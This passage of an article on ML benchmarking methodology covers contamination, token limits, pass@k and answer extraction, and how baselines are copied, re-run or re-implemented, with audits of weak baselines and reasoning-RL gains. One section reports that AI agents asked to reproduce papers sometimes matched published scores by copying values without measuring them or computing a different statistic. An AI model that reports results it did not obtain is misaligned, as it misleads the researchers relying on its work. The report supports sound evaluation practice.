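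Most people who use a commercial model can't search its training data, so the practical way to avoid contamination is to test on questions written after the training ended. New questions may also be harder, so a lower score on them doesn't by itself prove contamination. *Do You Even Need More Data?* (2026) therefore ran the baseline on the new questions too. The zero-shot language models did worse on eight datasets published after October 2024 than on older ones, but the baseline, a specialised model for tables that learned from 16 labelled examples, fell by a similar amount. This suggests that the new datasets were harder for all the models and that contamination explains little of the language models' scores on the old ones.

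Contamination matters less when the prompted model scores below the fine-tuned baselines. Li and colleagues could not rule it out, but noted that it would have helped the language models, which still scored lower.

### The limit on answer length

A short limit on output tokens favours the BERT baseline. The language model has to write out every term it finds and can be cut off before it finishes, whereas BERT only attaches a label to each word of the input.

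Han and colleagues tested nine fine-tuned language models at several token limits. At 900 tokens, about 80 to 87 of the 433 test sentences hit the limit. These were the longest lists and held about half of the terms in the test. The eight models with 13 billion parameters or more found 57% to 59% of the terms in these sentences and 91% to 94% in the others.

| System | F1 at 900 tokens | F1 at the larger limit |
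|---|---|---|
| Eight fine-tuned language models, 13 billion parameters or more | 81.7 to 83.0 | 88.2 to 91.4 |
| Fine-tuned language model, 1.8 billion parameters | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| Two BERT baselines (no limit applies) | 83.6 and 84.1 | 83.6 and 84.1 |

All eight larger models scored below both baselines when answers were limited to 900 tokens and above both at the larger limit, which was 4,096 tokens for most models and 2,600 for two. The ranking therefore depended on a setting that papers often don't report. BERT also found fewer of the terms in the long sentences, so those sentences were harder in other ways, and cut-off answers explain most of the loss but perhaps not all of it.

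Short token limits affect reasoning models even more, because these models use up tokens before they get to the answer. In *Beyond the greenwash* (2026), short limits left about 95% of two reasoning models' responses without a machine-readable answer.

When a paper compares methods, the limit on answer length should be high enough that almost no answer reaches it, and the paper should report how many do. A company that can afford only 900 tokens per document should test with that limit, because its answers would be cut off at the same point in practice.

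### Several attempts against one

The model in the earlier example always gets 300 of the 500 questions right and has an even chance on 129 others, so it averages 72.9%. Its pass@5 is 85.0%, because at least one of five attempts succeeds on nearly all of the 129. The baseline gives the same answer every time, so five attempts would leave it at 70.8%. Switching to pass@5 therefore raises the model's lead from about 2 points to about 14.

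Tu and colleagues describe this problem in research on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a training method that rewards a model when software confirms that its answer is correct. Papers often give the trained model many attempts per question but the original model only one or five. When other researchers gave both models the same number of attempts, the gap often shrank. This suggests that the training partly teaches a model to use fewer attempts to find answers it could already reach. Tu and colleagues also cite studies in which training produced solutions that repeated sampling from the original model did not, so this effect doesn't explain every gain.

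One re-evaluation tested seven trained models under the same setup, averaging 32 single attempts per problem. Six of the seven published scores on the AIME 2024 competition were higher than the re-evaluated ones, by between 1.3 and 15.8 points. On the other benchmarks, the differences went both ways. Differences in the number of attempts can't explain all of these gaps, because several papers had reported an average over 32 or 64 attempts, which doesn't raise the expected score. Prompts and dataset versions also differed, and AIME 2024 has only 30 problems. The comparison shows how much a score depends on the setup, but it doesn't measure how far each model's lead over its original version would shrink.

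The proposed standard requires the same number of attempts for both models and a curve of accuracy against the number of attempts. A lead that holds along the whole curve is more convincing than one at a single point.

That remedy works when both models sample their answers, but not when one is a classifier that always returns the same label. Authors can instead score one attempt from each system, or take a vote among copies of the baseline trained with different seeds. In the scam study, each language model answered five times and the majority answer counted. The best result in the study of clinical trials came from a vote of three language models. A fair baseline for either would be a vote among several trained BERT models.

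### Answers that the software cannot read

A classifier always outputs one of its labels, but a language model may refuse, ramble or put the answer in an unexpected place, so its score depends partly on how the harness extracts the answer. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports an experiment that scored one set of generated answers to 1,319 school mathematics problems with three extraction rules. Accuracy was 90.4% when the rule took the last number in the text, 87.9% when it took the number after an agreed marker, and 54.6% when it looked for certain phrases or an equals sign.

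The next decision is how to score outputs with no readable answer. If the prompted model answers 365 of the 500 questions correctly and 20 answers are unreadable, counting those 20 as wrong gives an accuracy of 73.0%, while leaving them out gives 76.0% (365 of 480). *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which a security benchmark drops invalid answers. One model gave only two readable answers out of 1,000, both correct, so its accuracy on that benchmark would be 100%.

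*JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese medical licensing questions, counts refusals and unreadable answers as wrong, so every model is scored on the same number of questions. This is the better default, and it suits the user's question because an unreadable answer is useless, but it rewards guessing. Tu and colleagues found that a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model left 1,136 factual questions unanswered, while a version trained to reason left only 103 but was slightly less accurate on the questions both attempted. They recommend reporting the number of unanswered questions and the accuracy on questions both models attempted alongside the total score.

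Dropping unreadable answers does little harm when there are hardly any. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) excludes them, but its software could read 99.9% of the answers.

When comparing methods, authors should also help the model produce an answer the harness can read, or they will be measuring its formatting. Software can force the output into a fixed structure, but this can lower scores. When Han and colleagues forced one reasoning model's whole response into their format, its zero-shot F1 fell from 15 to 0. *Beyond the greenwash* let the models reason freely and then asked for the choice in a separate, structured step, which made 96% to 100% of the answers usable. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) reports the share of readable answers beside each accuracy, so readers can tell a wrong answer from one the harness couldn't read.

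### The test questions

Two systems can take "the same test" and still face different questions, or the same questions in different proportions.

Topcuoglu and colleagues collected 2,742 messages and labelled each as a scam, clean or uncertain. They fine-tuned BERT on 1,200 of them and tested it on 300, 100 from each class, and it got 59% right. The prompted language models were tested on the whole collection, in which 47% of the messages were scams. The best OpenAI model got 64% and Llama 3.1 70B got 61%, both slightly above BERT's score.

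These figures aren't comparable because the language models were good at spotting scams and poor at recognising uncertain messages. Averaging a model's accuracy over the three kinds of message estimates its score on a balanced test. With the same prompt, this average is 58% for the OpenAI model and 54% for Llama, so BERT's 59% would be level with the best model or just ahead.

The order reversed when a security company ran both BERT and Llama 3.1 70B on 59,991 of its own messages. Llama got 60% right, close to its earlier score, while BERT fell to 39%. Answering "scam" every time would have scored 52%. BERT had done well on test messages from the same collection as its training messages, but the company's messages came from a different source. A test set split off from the training data therefore favours a fine-tuned baseline whenever the data in real use will be different. Topcuoglu and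 colleagues suggest that retraining BERT on the new kind of data might close the gap. Comparing the models after that retraining would be the relevant test for a company with labelled messages of its own.

The proportions of groups and outcomes in the test set also affect fairness scores. Li and colleagues noticed that earlier papers favouring language models had used test sets with equal numbers from each group and outcome. They ran the same prompting methods on balanced sets and on sets with the natural proportions. In the income task, the gap between men and women in the rate of favourable predictions averaged 7.4 points on the balanced sets and 16.2 points on the natural ones. They did not run the traditional classifiers on the balanced sets, so those might also have looked fairer there.

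In the clinical-trial study, the two systems were not evaluated on the same test. The task was to decide whether an outcome reported in a trial matches the one the researchers originally planned to measure, which helps detect undisclosed changes of outcome. Three prompted models, combined by vote, reached an F1 of 78. The fine-tuned BERT models scored 87 to 90, but Ajdovec and colleagues took those scores from a 2019 paper.

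That paper used a dataset of 3,043 pairs that still contained duplicates. Ajdovec and colleagues removed 247 of them, set aside 300 pairs for tuning and tested on the remaining 2,496. A trained model can get a test pair right from memory if its training data contained a duplicate, so removing duplicates probably made the task harder. The prompted models also had only 300 labelled pairs for tuning, and none had more than 8 billion parameters, because they had to fit on one graphics card. The 10-point gap combines the effects of all these differences, and extra runs can't separate them. Training BERT on the same 300 pairs and testing it on the same 2,496 would show how much of the gap is due to the method.

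## Should a baseline's score be copied, re-run or re-implemented?

The clinical-trial study copied its BERT scores from a 2019 paper, which takes the least work. Researchers can instead run the code that the baseline's creators released, or re-implement the method from its description.

The choice can change the result of the comparison. In the invented paper, the authors trained the baseline themselves and got 70.8. Suppose the paper that introduced the baseline reported 72.4 on the same 500 questions. The prompted model leads the first score by 2.1 points but the second by only 0.5.

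| Route | Main advantage | Main risks |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the published score | the creators tuned their own method | different questions, harness or metric code |
| Re-run the released code | the same program that produced the score | missing settings, changed libraries, lost data |
| Re-implement the method | possible when no code exists, and tests the description | bugs, and a writer who doesn't know the method well |

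Many papers use "reproduce" and "replicate" interchangeably for re-running and re-implementing a baseline, so a reader has to check which one a paper means. Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?*, reserve "reproducibility" for a different team using the original code and data, and "replicability" for a different team using different code or data.

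### Copying the published score

A method's creators know it well and want it to score highly, so they have probably tuned it more carefully than an outsider would. But their score also depends on their questions, harness and metric code, any of which may differ from those in the new paper.

Metric code matters most when the score is more complicated than a percentage of right answers. BLEU, for many years the main automatic score for translations, measures how many short runs of words a translation shares with a human one, so the score depends on how the software splits text into words. Chen, Belouadi and Eger (2022) recount in *Reproducibility Issues for BERT-based Evaluation Metrics* that Post showed in 2018 that BLEU scores from different papers were not comparable, mainly because researchers prepared text in different ways and often didn't describe how.

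Copying a published score may do little harm on a simple test with a modern reasoning model, though even multiple-choice tests come in several versions. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, compared four public programs for running GPQA Diamond, a science test with 198 questions. Each program worded the instructions differently, and the default temperatures were 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for one of OpenAI's open models, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%, which was no wider than the variation it saw between runs of a single version. The scores that developers publish for this benchmark also match independent runs.

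Copied scores are much less reliable for agents. On SWE-bench Verified, changing only the scaffold moved the score by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. The set of problems can also differ between scores. OpenAI evaluated two of its models on only 477 of the benchmark's 500 problems because of infrastructure trouble.

With open models, the company that hosts the model also affects the score, and someone who copies the score from a table can't see that effect. Epoch AI sent the same GPQA questions to several hosts. Some returned errors under load, which Epoch counted as wrong answers, and some cut answers off below their advertised length limit. One host never received the setting for how long the model should reason, so the low, medium and high settings all performed the same. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported a difference of 23 points on τ-bench between its own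 interface and the standard one.

Copying a score also usually rules out a paired comparison, because published tables rarely include the baseline's answer to each question. In the earlier worked example, using an unpaired comparison raises the standard error of a single-run gap from 2.1 points to 2.8.

Copying a baseline's score works best when a benchmark's organisers run every system on the same questions with the same scoring code. Otherwise, authors should at least mark which numbers they copied and from where.

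### Re-running the released code

A released program ought to give the published score again, but it often doesn't. Belz, Shimorina and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing*, collected 549 pairs of scores in which a later team had re-run or rebuilt a published system under conditions as close to the original as possible. In 36 cases the later team got no score, for example because the code didn't work. Of the other 513 scores, 77 matched the original exactly, which is 15.0%. (The review prints 14.03%, which is 77 out of all 549.)

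Of the 436 scores that differed, 258 (59.2%) were lower than the original and 178 were higher. About three in five differed by more than 1% of the original score, and about one in four by more than 5%.

Re-running a baseline will, on average, give a lower score than copying the published one, which makes the new system look better by comparison. Belz and colleagues call the cause unclear. The winner's curse described earlier is a likely contributor, in which case the lower score is more accurate. But missing settings and mistakes by the second team would also lower scores, and the review can't separate these causes.

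An exact match is also too strict a test for a system whose score varies from run to run. *ReproBridge* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) used a better one on 36 papers with released code from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026. Five people independently re-ran each main result from the same copy of the code, and a published score passed if it fell inside the 95% prediction interval calculated from the five new scores.

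Of 1,463 results, 70.3% passed, 12.5% ran but disagreed with the paper, 12.7% couldn't run because of missing files, software conflicts or defects in the code, and 4.4% needed too much computing power or restricted access. Among results that ran, 15% disagreed, whereas chance would have put only about 5% outside the interval if every re-run had been faithful. The rate for ordinary papers is probably worse, since Wang and colleagues had already dropped papers whose code or data they couldn't obtain.

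Some of the faults would mislead an author who only checks that the program finishes. One paper's released code gave all 10,000 validation images the same label. An AI agent using that code measured an error score of 8.898 for one model. After a repair it got 2.288, close to the published 2.303. In another case, the paper gave a learning rate that was a tenth of the one in its code. Wang and colleagues searched for such contradictions and found 238, affecting 669 results.

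Chen and colleagues tried to reproduce four automatic metrics that use BERT to judge translations. A good metric agrees with human ratings, so the reported figure is a correlation with those ratings. Three of the four had serious problems:

- For MoverScore, five of seven results matched exactly and two came out lower. Its creators explained privately that they had prepared the text differently for those two languages, which neither the paper nor the code revealed.
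- For SentSim, the original program had compared the metric with the wrong column of a data file instead of the human ratings. This raised its scores by 5 points.
- For BaryScore, the authors had reported weaker results for a competing metric than Chen and colleagues obtained.

The SentSim error shows that a successful re-run doesn't prove a score is correct, because a team that used the same file and program would have got the same inflated number.

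#### Software that no longer installs

Code also stops working as its libraries change. Momeni, Sajid and Kiesel (2026), in *From Guidelines to Practice*, watched 47 people try to run published methods from computational social science. The researchers had first confirmed that every program worked. With the original documentation, 72.2% of participants finished the task. The figure was 84.2% with improved documentation and 90.0% with a ready-made software environment as well.

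These groups had only 18, 19 and 10 people, and the differences were not statistically significant. The evidence on errors is stronger, because faults in the repository, such as missing files and broken dependencies, were significantly rarer with the ready-made environment. Finishing the task meant that the code ran, and nobody checked whether the output matched a published result, so these figures are an upper limit on reproduction.

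If a baseline uses a commercial language model, the provider can also change or withdraw the model. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (2025) examined 69 software-engineering studies that used such models and found only five fit for a reproduction attempt. It partly reproduced two of the five and fully reproduced none.

### Writing the method anew

When no code exists, researchers have to re-implement the method from the paper. The largest attempt at this is Edward Raff's 2019 study, which covered 255 papers and used none of their authors' code. Raff counted a paper as reproduced if at least 75% of its claims held up, and 63.5% of the papers met that standard. Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, report that the rate rose to 84% after Raff contacted the original authors, so emailing a baseline's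 creators may help more than another week of debugging.

Gundersen and colleagues suspect that Raff's 63.5% is too high for a typical researcher. Raff worked for years on one family of methods and got better at it with practice. Gundersen's team knew less about the papers it chose and spent at most 40 hours on each. It tried 15 highly cited papers that shared their data but not their code, and reproduced at least part of five. The team's position is closer to that of an author who needs a baseline from an unfamiliar field by a deadline.

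Most of the papers whose results could not be reproduced had described their data badly. In five studies, the dataset available online differed from the one the paper described, and in four, the paper didn't explain how it split the data into training, validation and test sets. None of these nine studies was successfully reproduced. Someone re-implementing a baseline should therefore establish which data and splits the paper used before writing any of the model.

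A re-implementation can also be correct and still miss the published score. *Executable Science*, a paper on repeating neuroscience findings, reproduced a published result by running the original code. Its own re-implementation then scored much lower, because the shared code differed from the method described in the original paper. Without that code, the researchers could easily have concluded that the method didn't work or that their own program had a bug.

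### Letting AI agents do it

AI agents have made re-running a baseline much easier. Wang and colleagues gave four agents the papers and original code for 1,029 results that people had already reproduced. Success rates ranged from 67.6% for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 89.2% for Claude Opus 5. When the agents instead got a package with repaired code, a working environment, launch scripts and a written guide, all four succeeded on 91% to 95% of the results. Much of the gap between the weaker and stronger agents therefore came from their ability to fill in missing details.

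These rates depend on the tolerance. Replacing the 95% interval with an 80% one lowered Gemini's success rate with the original code from about 68% to 48%.

Agents also sometimes match a published score without properly reproducing it. The agents that Wang and colleagues tested could see the published score, so a second AI system checked how they got each result. It rejected 173 of the 869 matching scores that Gemini produced from the original code, for faults such as copying a value without measuring it or calculating a different statistic. Another AI checker rejected 119 of the same scores, so the exact rate is uncertain. An author who uses an agent to run a baseline should trace the reported score back to a run.

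Reproducing a result is harder when less was released with the paper. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on reproducing one result from each of 100 NeurIPS papers. The table gives the best agent's reproduction rate in each group.

| What the authors released | What the agent had to do | Best agent's success |
|---|---|---|
| code, data and trained weights | run the evaluation | 41% |
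| code and data | train the model, then evaluate it | 27% |
| data only | write the method, train and evaluate | 15% |

The agents were mostly cheaper open models, since Claude, GPT and Gemini cost too much for the study, and each agent made one attempt per paper. Stronger agents would probably do better at all three levels. There were also no human reproductions to compare with. In 76 of the 400 attempts, an agent ran the right experiment but missed the target, and Salunkhe and colleagues can't tell how many of those misses came from variation between seeds.

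Their most useful finding for baselines is that the agents' most common mistake, in 63 attempts, was to write the method without checking any part of it against a number in the paper. The successful agents that had to rebuild something compared the rebuilt part with a published number before running the full experiment.

Other results show a similar gap between re-running and rebuilding. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), Claude Code got 93.4% of tasks right with the original code and data, and OpenAI's Codex got 62.1%. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026), the agents worked without the original code, and just over 40% of the coefficients and standard errors produced by the strongest agents matched the originals exactly after rounding. The two studies used different papers and measures, so comparing them gives only a rough idea of the gap's size.

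A single failed attempt to reproduce a published score is weak evidence against it. In a 2026 challenge organised by Hugging Face, 1,221 people used coding agents to test 2,226 ICML papers. *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* (Abid) reports that an automated judge accepted at least one claim as verified in 51% of the papers, and that 266 papers reproduced fully. Independent teams got conflicting results for 242 papers.

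### The argument over released code

Conferences now encourage authors to publish their code, partly so that others can run it as a baseline. Raff and Farris (2022) argue in *A Siren Song of Open Source Reproducibility* that this emphasis is misguided because code lets people repeat a result without understanding what produced it.

Raff and Farris's main example is word2vec, an influential 2013 method for turning words into lists of numbers. Researchers studied it through the released code or direct translations of that code, and for six years nobody publicly documented that the code's steps differ from those in the paper. Raff and Farris argue that without the code, people would have tried and failed to rebuild the method from the paper, then pressed its authors for a correct description. They also think that released code tempts authors to leave details out of the paper and reviewers to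 accept that "it works" without checking that it does what the paper describes.

Raff and Farris object to treating shared code as a solution and to making sharing compulsory, but not to sharing itself. They offer no evidence that withholding code improves matters, and they admit they don't know how to design a good experiment to test this.

Gundersen and colleagues provide some evidence on the other side. They reproduced at least part of six of the seven papers that shared both code and data (86%), compared with 33% of the 15 that shared only data. Badly documented or incomplete code hardly mattered, as long as people could read it. Twelve of the 22 papers described their implementation ambiguously, and code resolves that kind of ambiguity.

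The sample is small, though, and Fisher's exact test, a significance test for small counts, gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.06. Authors who share code may also be more careful in general, which would raise their success rate for a different reason. The same caution applies to an estimate in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026). They found that the share of papers with both open code and open data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024, and inferred that the share of reproducible papers rose from 28% to 64%. They based this inference on Gundersen and colleagues' two percentages, which come from 22 papers published up to 2016, and didn't test any of the papers they counted.

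The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Gundersen and colleagues accept that code may contain errors or differ from the method in the paper, and Raff and Farris accept that code makes a result easier to repeat. Released code is the best way to get a baseline's score, but the label in the results table refers to the method as the paper describes it. If the code and the paper differ, researchers have to decide which one they are testing. Wang and colleagues follow the paper and record the discrepancy. Following the code is also reasonable when the published score evidently came from it, as long as the researchers explain how it differs from the paper.

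### A procedure for reporting a baseline

If a baseline is run directly on a new benchmark, a low score is hard to interpret. The method may not suit the new data, the tuning may be poor, or the code may be broken. The steps below, taken in order, separate these explanations.

1. Reproduce a published score on the original data, with the original settings and several seeds. If the main experiment is too expensive, use the cheapest one that still supports the paper's central claim, as Salunkhe and colleagues did.
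2. Tune the baseline on the new benchmark's validation set, which holds labelled questions separate from the test. State the number of tries, and give the new system the same number.
3. Print both the published score and the score obtained on the original data, beside the baseline's score on the new benchmark.
4. Explain any gap between the published and obtained scores, or state that the cause is unknown.

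Before trying to reproduce a baseline, authors should decide how close to the published score counts as success. In a 2020 shared task that Belz and colleagues describe, four teams tried to reproduce the same essay-grading system and found similarly large deviations from its published scores, but only one concluded that the reproduction had failed.

Researchers who re-run a baseline should also choose the seeds and the number of runs before seeing any scores. Wang and colleagues imposed this rule to stop people from adjusting an experiment until it approached the published number. Researchers comparing a baseline with their own system have the opposite temptation, to stop looking for faults once the baseline scores lower. They can still legitimately correct a fault at any point if they can name it and keep a record of the runs before and after.

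### Checking 70.8 against a published 72.4

In the invented example, the researchers took the first step on the benchmark itself because the baseline's original paper used the same 500 questions. They got 70.8 ± 0.6 from three seeds, 1.6 points below the published score. The gap is 2.7 times their SD, which looks like a clear failure to reproduce it.

But the published 72.4 is also the score of one trained copy, and it falls within the prediction interval for one more copy (67.8 to 73.8). The table shows what would happen if more seeds gave the same mean and SD.

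| Seeds | 95% prediction interval | Published 72.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67.8 to 73.8 | inside |
| 5 | 69.0 to 72.6 | inside |
| 10 | 69.4 to 72.2 | outside |

With these numbers, at least seven seeds are needed to exclude the published score of 72.4. Three seeds can't show whether the reproduction succeeded or failed. A faulty copy of the baseline that loses 2.5 points in every run would also pass the check. An 80% interval is stricter. With three seeds it runs from 69.5 to 72.1, which excludes the published score, but this test would also reject one faithful reproduction in five.

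The check assumes that the published score is a single run. If it is the mean of three seeds, and the original runs had the same SD, the interval narrows to 68.7–72.9 with three new seeds and 69.9–71.7 with ten. If it is the best of ten seeds, it should be about 0.9 points above the average, which would explain more than half of the gap. The test questions must also be the same, since a different set of 500 could easily move the score by more than 1.6 points.

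Suppose the researchers do train ten copies, and the published score of 72.4 falls outside the interval. They compare the baseline's paper with its code and find that the code converts all the text to lower case, a step missing from the paper. With that step added, ten new copies average 72.1 with the same SD, and the interval from 70.7 to 73.5 includes the published score. The table should then list 72.1 for the baseline, with the published 72.4 beside it and a sentence about the missing step. The prompted model's lead falls from 2.1 points to 0.8.

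If they never find the cause of the difference, they can still report both baseline scores and judge their claim against the higher one. In this case the claim would fail, because a lead of 0.5 points is about two or three questions out of 500.

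## How often do weak baselines explain a claimed gain?

Nobody has directly measured how often weak baselines explain a claimed gain. That would require taking a random sample of published comparisons, carefully rebuilding every baseline and counting the claims that failed. Some audits only compare published baseline scores with each other, which shows how common weak baselines are but not how many conclusions depend on them. Others re-run a few methods whose results looked doubtful. They show that a better baseline can erase a gain, but not how often that would happen in an ordinary paper.

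### Earlier audits

In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (2018), Melis, Dyer and Blunsom re-tested several network designs that had seemed to set records for predicting text. They tuned all of them with the same large automated search, and the LSTM, a design from the 1990s, beat the newer ones. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (2020), Musgrave, Belongie and Lim tested methods that train a network to place similar images close together. Papers had often claimed to more than double the accuracy of decade-old methods, but under equal conditions the improvement was marginal at best. In *Tune It or Don't Use It* (2021), Brigato and colleagues compared ordinary training with eight specialised methods for classifying images from few labelled examples. After they tuned three of its settings, ordinary training beat all but one of the eight.

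*Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (Dahl, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) collects similar reversals among optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model's weights during training. In 2020, Liu and colleagues reported that a modified version of Adam, a very common optimizer, beat the original. A year later, Ma and Yarats got equal or slightly better results from the original by tuning how its learning rate rises at the start of training. From 2010, researchers used one training problem to show the advantage of a more complex family of optimizers, but in 2022 Amid and colleagues found that a simple optimizer also did reasonably well on it after enough tuning.

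### Scores from 885 papers on graph learning

A much larger audit covers graph learning, in which models learn from networks of linked items, such as papers that cite each other or atoms in a molecule. Ritzert (2026), in *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, used a language model to extract each score, with its dataset and method, from the tables of published papers. By 15 October 2026 the collection held 27,723 results on 111 datasets from 885 peer-reviewed papers. Ritzert checked whether another paper had already published a significantly better score than each result for the same method on the same dataset.

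In 67.1% of the papers, at least one result had a better score already on record. The same was true of 16.8% of the individual results that could be compared, or 24.8% if scores published later also count.

Ritzert also measured how much of the gap between a baseline and the best method the better score would close. Suppose a paper reports 70 for a baseline, another paper reports 76 for the same baseline, and the best score of any method is 80. The better score then closes 60% of the gap. Among results for which a better score was on record, that score closed at least half of the gap in 38.5% of cases, or between 6% and 10% of all comparable results.

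The share was highest, at 75%, on LRGB, a group of benchmarks that require a model to connect distant parts of a graph. The paper that introduced LRGB had under-reported the scores of the graph convolutional network, a simple standard baseline. In a 2023 re-test that Ritzert co-wrote, the network scored high enough to be the best method on one of the datasets, and the gains of newer designs were smaller than they had looked.

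#### How far to trust the figures

Extraction errors probably make the figures too low. On ten hand-annotated papers, 99.2% of the extracted results were correct after Ritzert had removed rows already known to be incompatible. But the software found only 63.9% of the results it should have found, and a better score that it missed can't be used to show that a baseline was weak.

Differences between experiments can make weak baselines seem more common than they are. Two papers may add different extras to a baseline but keep the same name for it, or they may split the data differently. Ritzert's software rejects results whose stated metric or split doesn't match, but it treats "GCN" and "GCN (tuned)" as one method and relies on authors to rename larger modifications. The rates were lower on OGB, a benchmark suite with a public leaderboard, and Ritzert attributes this to how easily authors can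 look up the best score there. But OGB also fixes its data splits and scoring code, so the higher rates elsewhere may come partly from papers that in effect ran different tests.

When both results had an SD, Ritzert used Welch's t-test at the 5% level and assumed four runs if a paper didn't state the number. This assumption is cautious if the true number was higher, as it often is, but the test underestimates the spread if the number after the ± was really an SE. When only one result had an SD, Ritzert treated the other as exact, which raises the rate of false differences from 5% to about 11% with four runs of each. When neither had an SD, Ritzert counted any difference as significant. About one paper in five reports no SDs.

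The most serious problem is that the best score on record is the highest of many noisy scores. Suppose 20 earlier papers ran a baseline as well as the new paper did. If their scores are normally distributed, at least one will be significantly higher than the new paper's about 21% of the time. With five earlier papers, the figure is about 9%. On popular datasets, sound baselines could therefore produce a rate close to the 16.8% that Ritzert found. The figure for whole papers is even more vulnerable to false flags, because it includes any paper with at least one flagged result and the average paper has 31 extracted results. If the test wrongly flagged 2.5% of results, a paper with 30 comparable results would contain at least one false flag 53% of the time.

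Noise is a poor explanation for gaps as large as those on LRGB. But where many methods have similar scores near the top of a leaderboard, a small difference due to luck can close half of the remaining gap. The audit is good evidence that many tables contain baselines well below the best published score, but weaker evidence of how many of those baselines scored low because they were run badly.

It also doesn't count how many new methods would lose their lead, since a flagged result may belong to a baseline that nobody expected to win. Its closest check uses the multilayer perceptron, a plain neural network that ignores the links between items. In 57.3% of papers that used the Cornell dataset, this network's best published score beat every other method in the paper. That score is again a maximum over the whole literature, including later work, but a method designed to use links should not lose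 to one that ignores them.

### Reinforcement learning under one protocol

Papers on training models to reason by reinforcement learning use the same model before that training as the baseline. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, found that such papers rarely measured scores in the same way. The original evaluations of 21 openly available models on the AIME 2024 competition used temperatures from 0 to 0.7, answer limits from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens, and 1 to 64 attempts per problem.

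They first ran nine models 20 times each. Scores varied between seeds by up to 15 points on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 and by up to 13 on the 40 problems of AMC 2023. They recommend at least ten runs on tests this small. Then they re-evaluated the published models on six mathematics benchmarks with one software setup and the best sampling settings for each model. The table gives the mean and SD for models built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

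| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, before RL | 64.3 ± 0.5 | 20.7 ± 3.8 | 8.7 ± 3.9 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 76.9 ± 1.8 | 22.7 ± 5.2 | 10.7 ± 3.4 |
| LIMR | 76.5 ± 0.4 | 30.7 ± 3.2 | 7.8 ± 3.3 |
| Oat-Zero | 79.4 ± 0.3 | 28.0 ± 3.1 | 8.8 ± 2.5 |
| Qwen's own instruction-tuned version | 82.9 ± 0.1 | 15.7 ± 3.9 | 10.7 ± 3.8 |

The three RL methods improved on the base model by 12 to 15 points on MATH-500, but the developer had already released a version fine-tuned to follow instructions, which scored higher than all three. Whether the RL methods appear to make progress therefore depends on which of the two a paper uses as its baseline. On AIME 2024, however, two of the RL models beat the instruction-tuned version by 12 and 15 points. On AIME 2025, which was published after the base model, all five models scored within three points of each other.

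RL helped models less if they had already learned from another model's written-out reasoning. The developers of Open-RS had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks. In the re-evaluation, the starting model scored 28.7 on AIME 2024, and three versions of Open-RS scored 28.9, 31.3 and 29.7. Hochlehnert and colleagues found robust gains across benchmarks for only one method built on this starting model, DeepScaleR, which reached 37.0.

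Hochlehnert and colleagues may have been slightly too harsh on the other methods. They argue partly that the improvements all lie within the range of the starting model's own runs, but this test is no better than checking whether SD bars overlap. STILL-3 scored 34.7 ± 5.5 on AIME 2024 against the starting model's 28.7 ± 4.8, with ten runs of each. Welch's test gives a p-value of about 0.02, yet they list STILL-3 among the methods without a significant improvement. It gained less than 2 points on AIME 2025 and on MATH-500, so their broader judgment that its gain is small still holds.

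### Seven papers with low starting scores

In the essay *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025) examined seven RL papers that had attracted wide attention on social media. They compared each paper's reported score for its untrained model with the developer's official figure or the standardised scores of Hochlehnert and colleagues. Most of the papers reported a much too low score for the untrained model. In quite a few, the trained model scored below the untrained model's properly measured score.

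Two of the papers reported surprising gains. *Spurious Rewards* reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved by 21.4 points on MATH-500 when training rewarded its answers at random. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, raised the score of the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 36.0% to 73.6% by training it on a single problem. The table replaces each paper's starting score with the one from Hochlehnert and colleagues.

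| Training | Starting score in the paper | Re-measured starting score | Score after training | Gain in the paper | Gain over the re-measured score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B model, random rewards | about 49 | 64.3 | about 70 | 21.4 | about 6 |
| 7B model, reward for answer format only | about 49 | 64.3 | about 65 | 16.4 | about 1 |
| 7B model, correct rewards | about 49 | 64.3 | about 78 | 28.8 | about 14 |
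| 1.5B model, one problem | 36.0 | 51.7 | 73.6 | 37.6 | 21.9 |

The re-measured score of 64.3 is probably about right. Prabhu co-wrote both audits, but two other groups measured 63.6 and 64.8 for the same untrained model. Qwen's own report gives 55.4 for the full MATH test, not the 500-problem subset.

A weakness of the last column is that it subtracts scores measured in different setups. If the better setup would also raise the trained model's score by 15 points, the gain would be as large as the paper reported. Chandak and colleagues could not check this because, as far as they knew, the papers' trained weights had not been released. They argue that the comparison still counts against the claims, because a gain that anyone could get by changing the prompt or the sampling settings is no evidence of new reasoning ability.

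*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) later settled part of the question by repeating the random-reward training on the 7B model and also testing the untrained model without the prompt template, the fixed wording placed around each question. Training raised the model's score only to about what the untrained model got without the template. The gain therefore largely reflects the model adapting to a template that had lowered its score, and a better setup would help the untrained model much more than the trained one.

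#### Replies and other explanations

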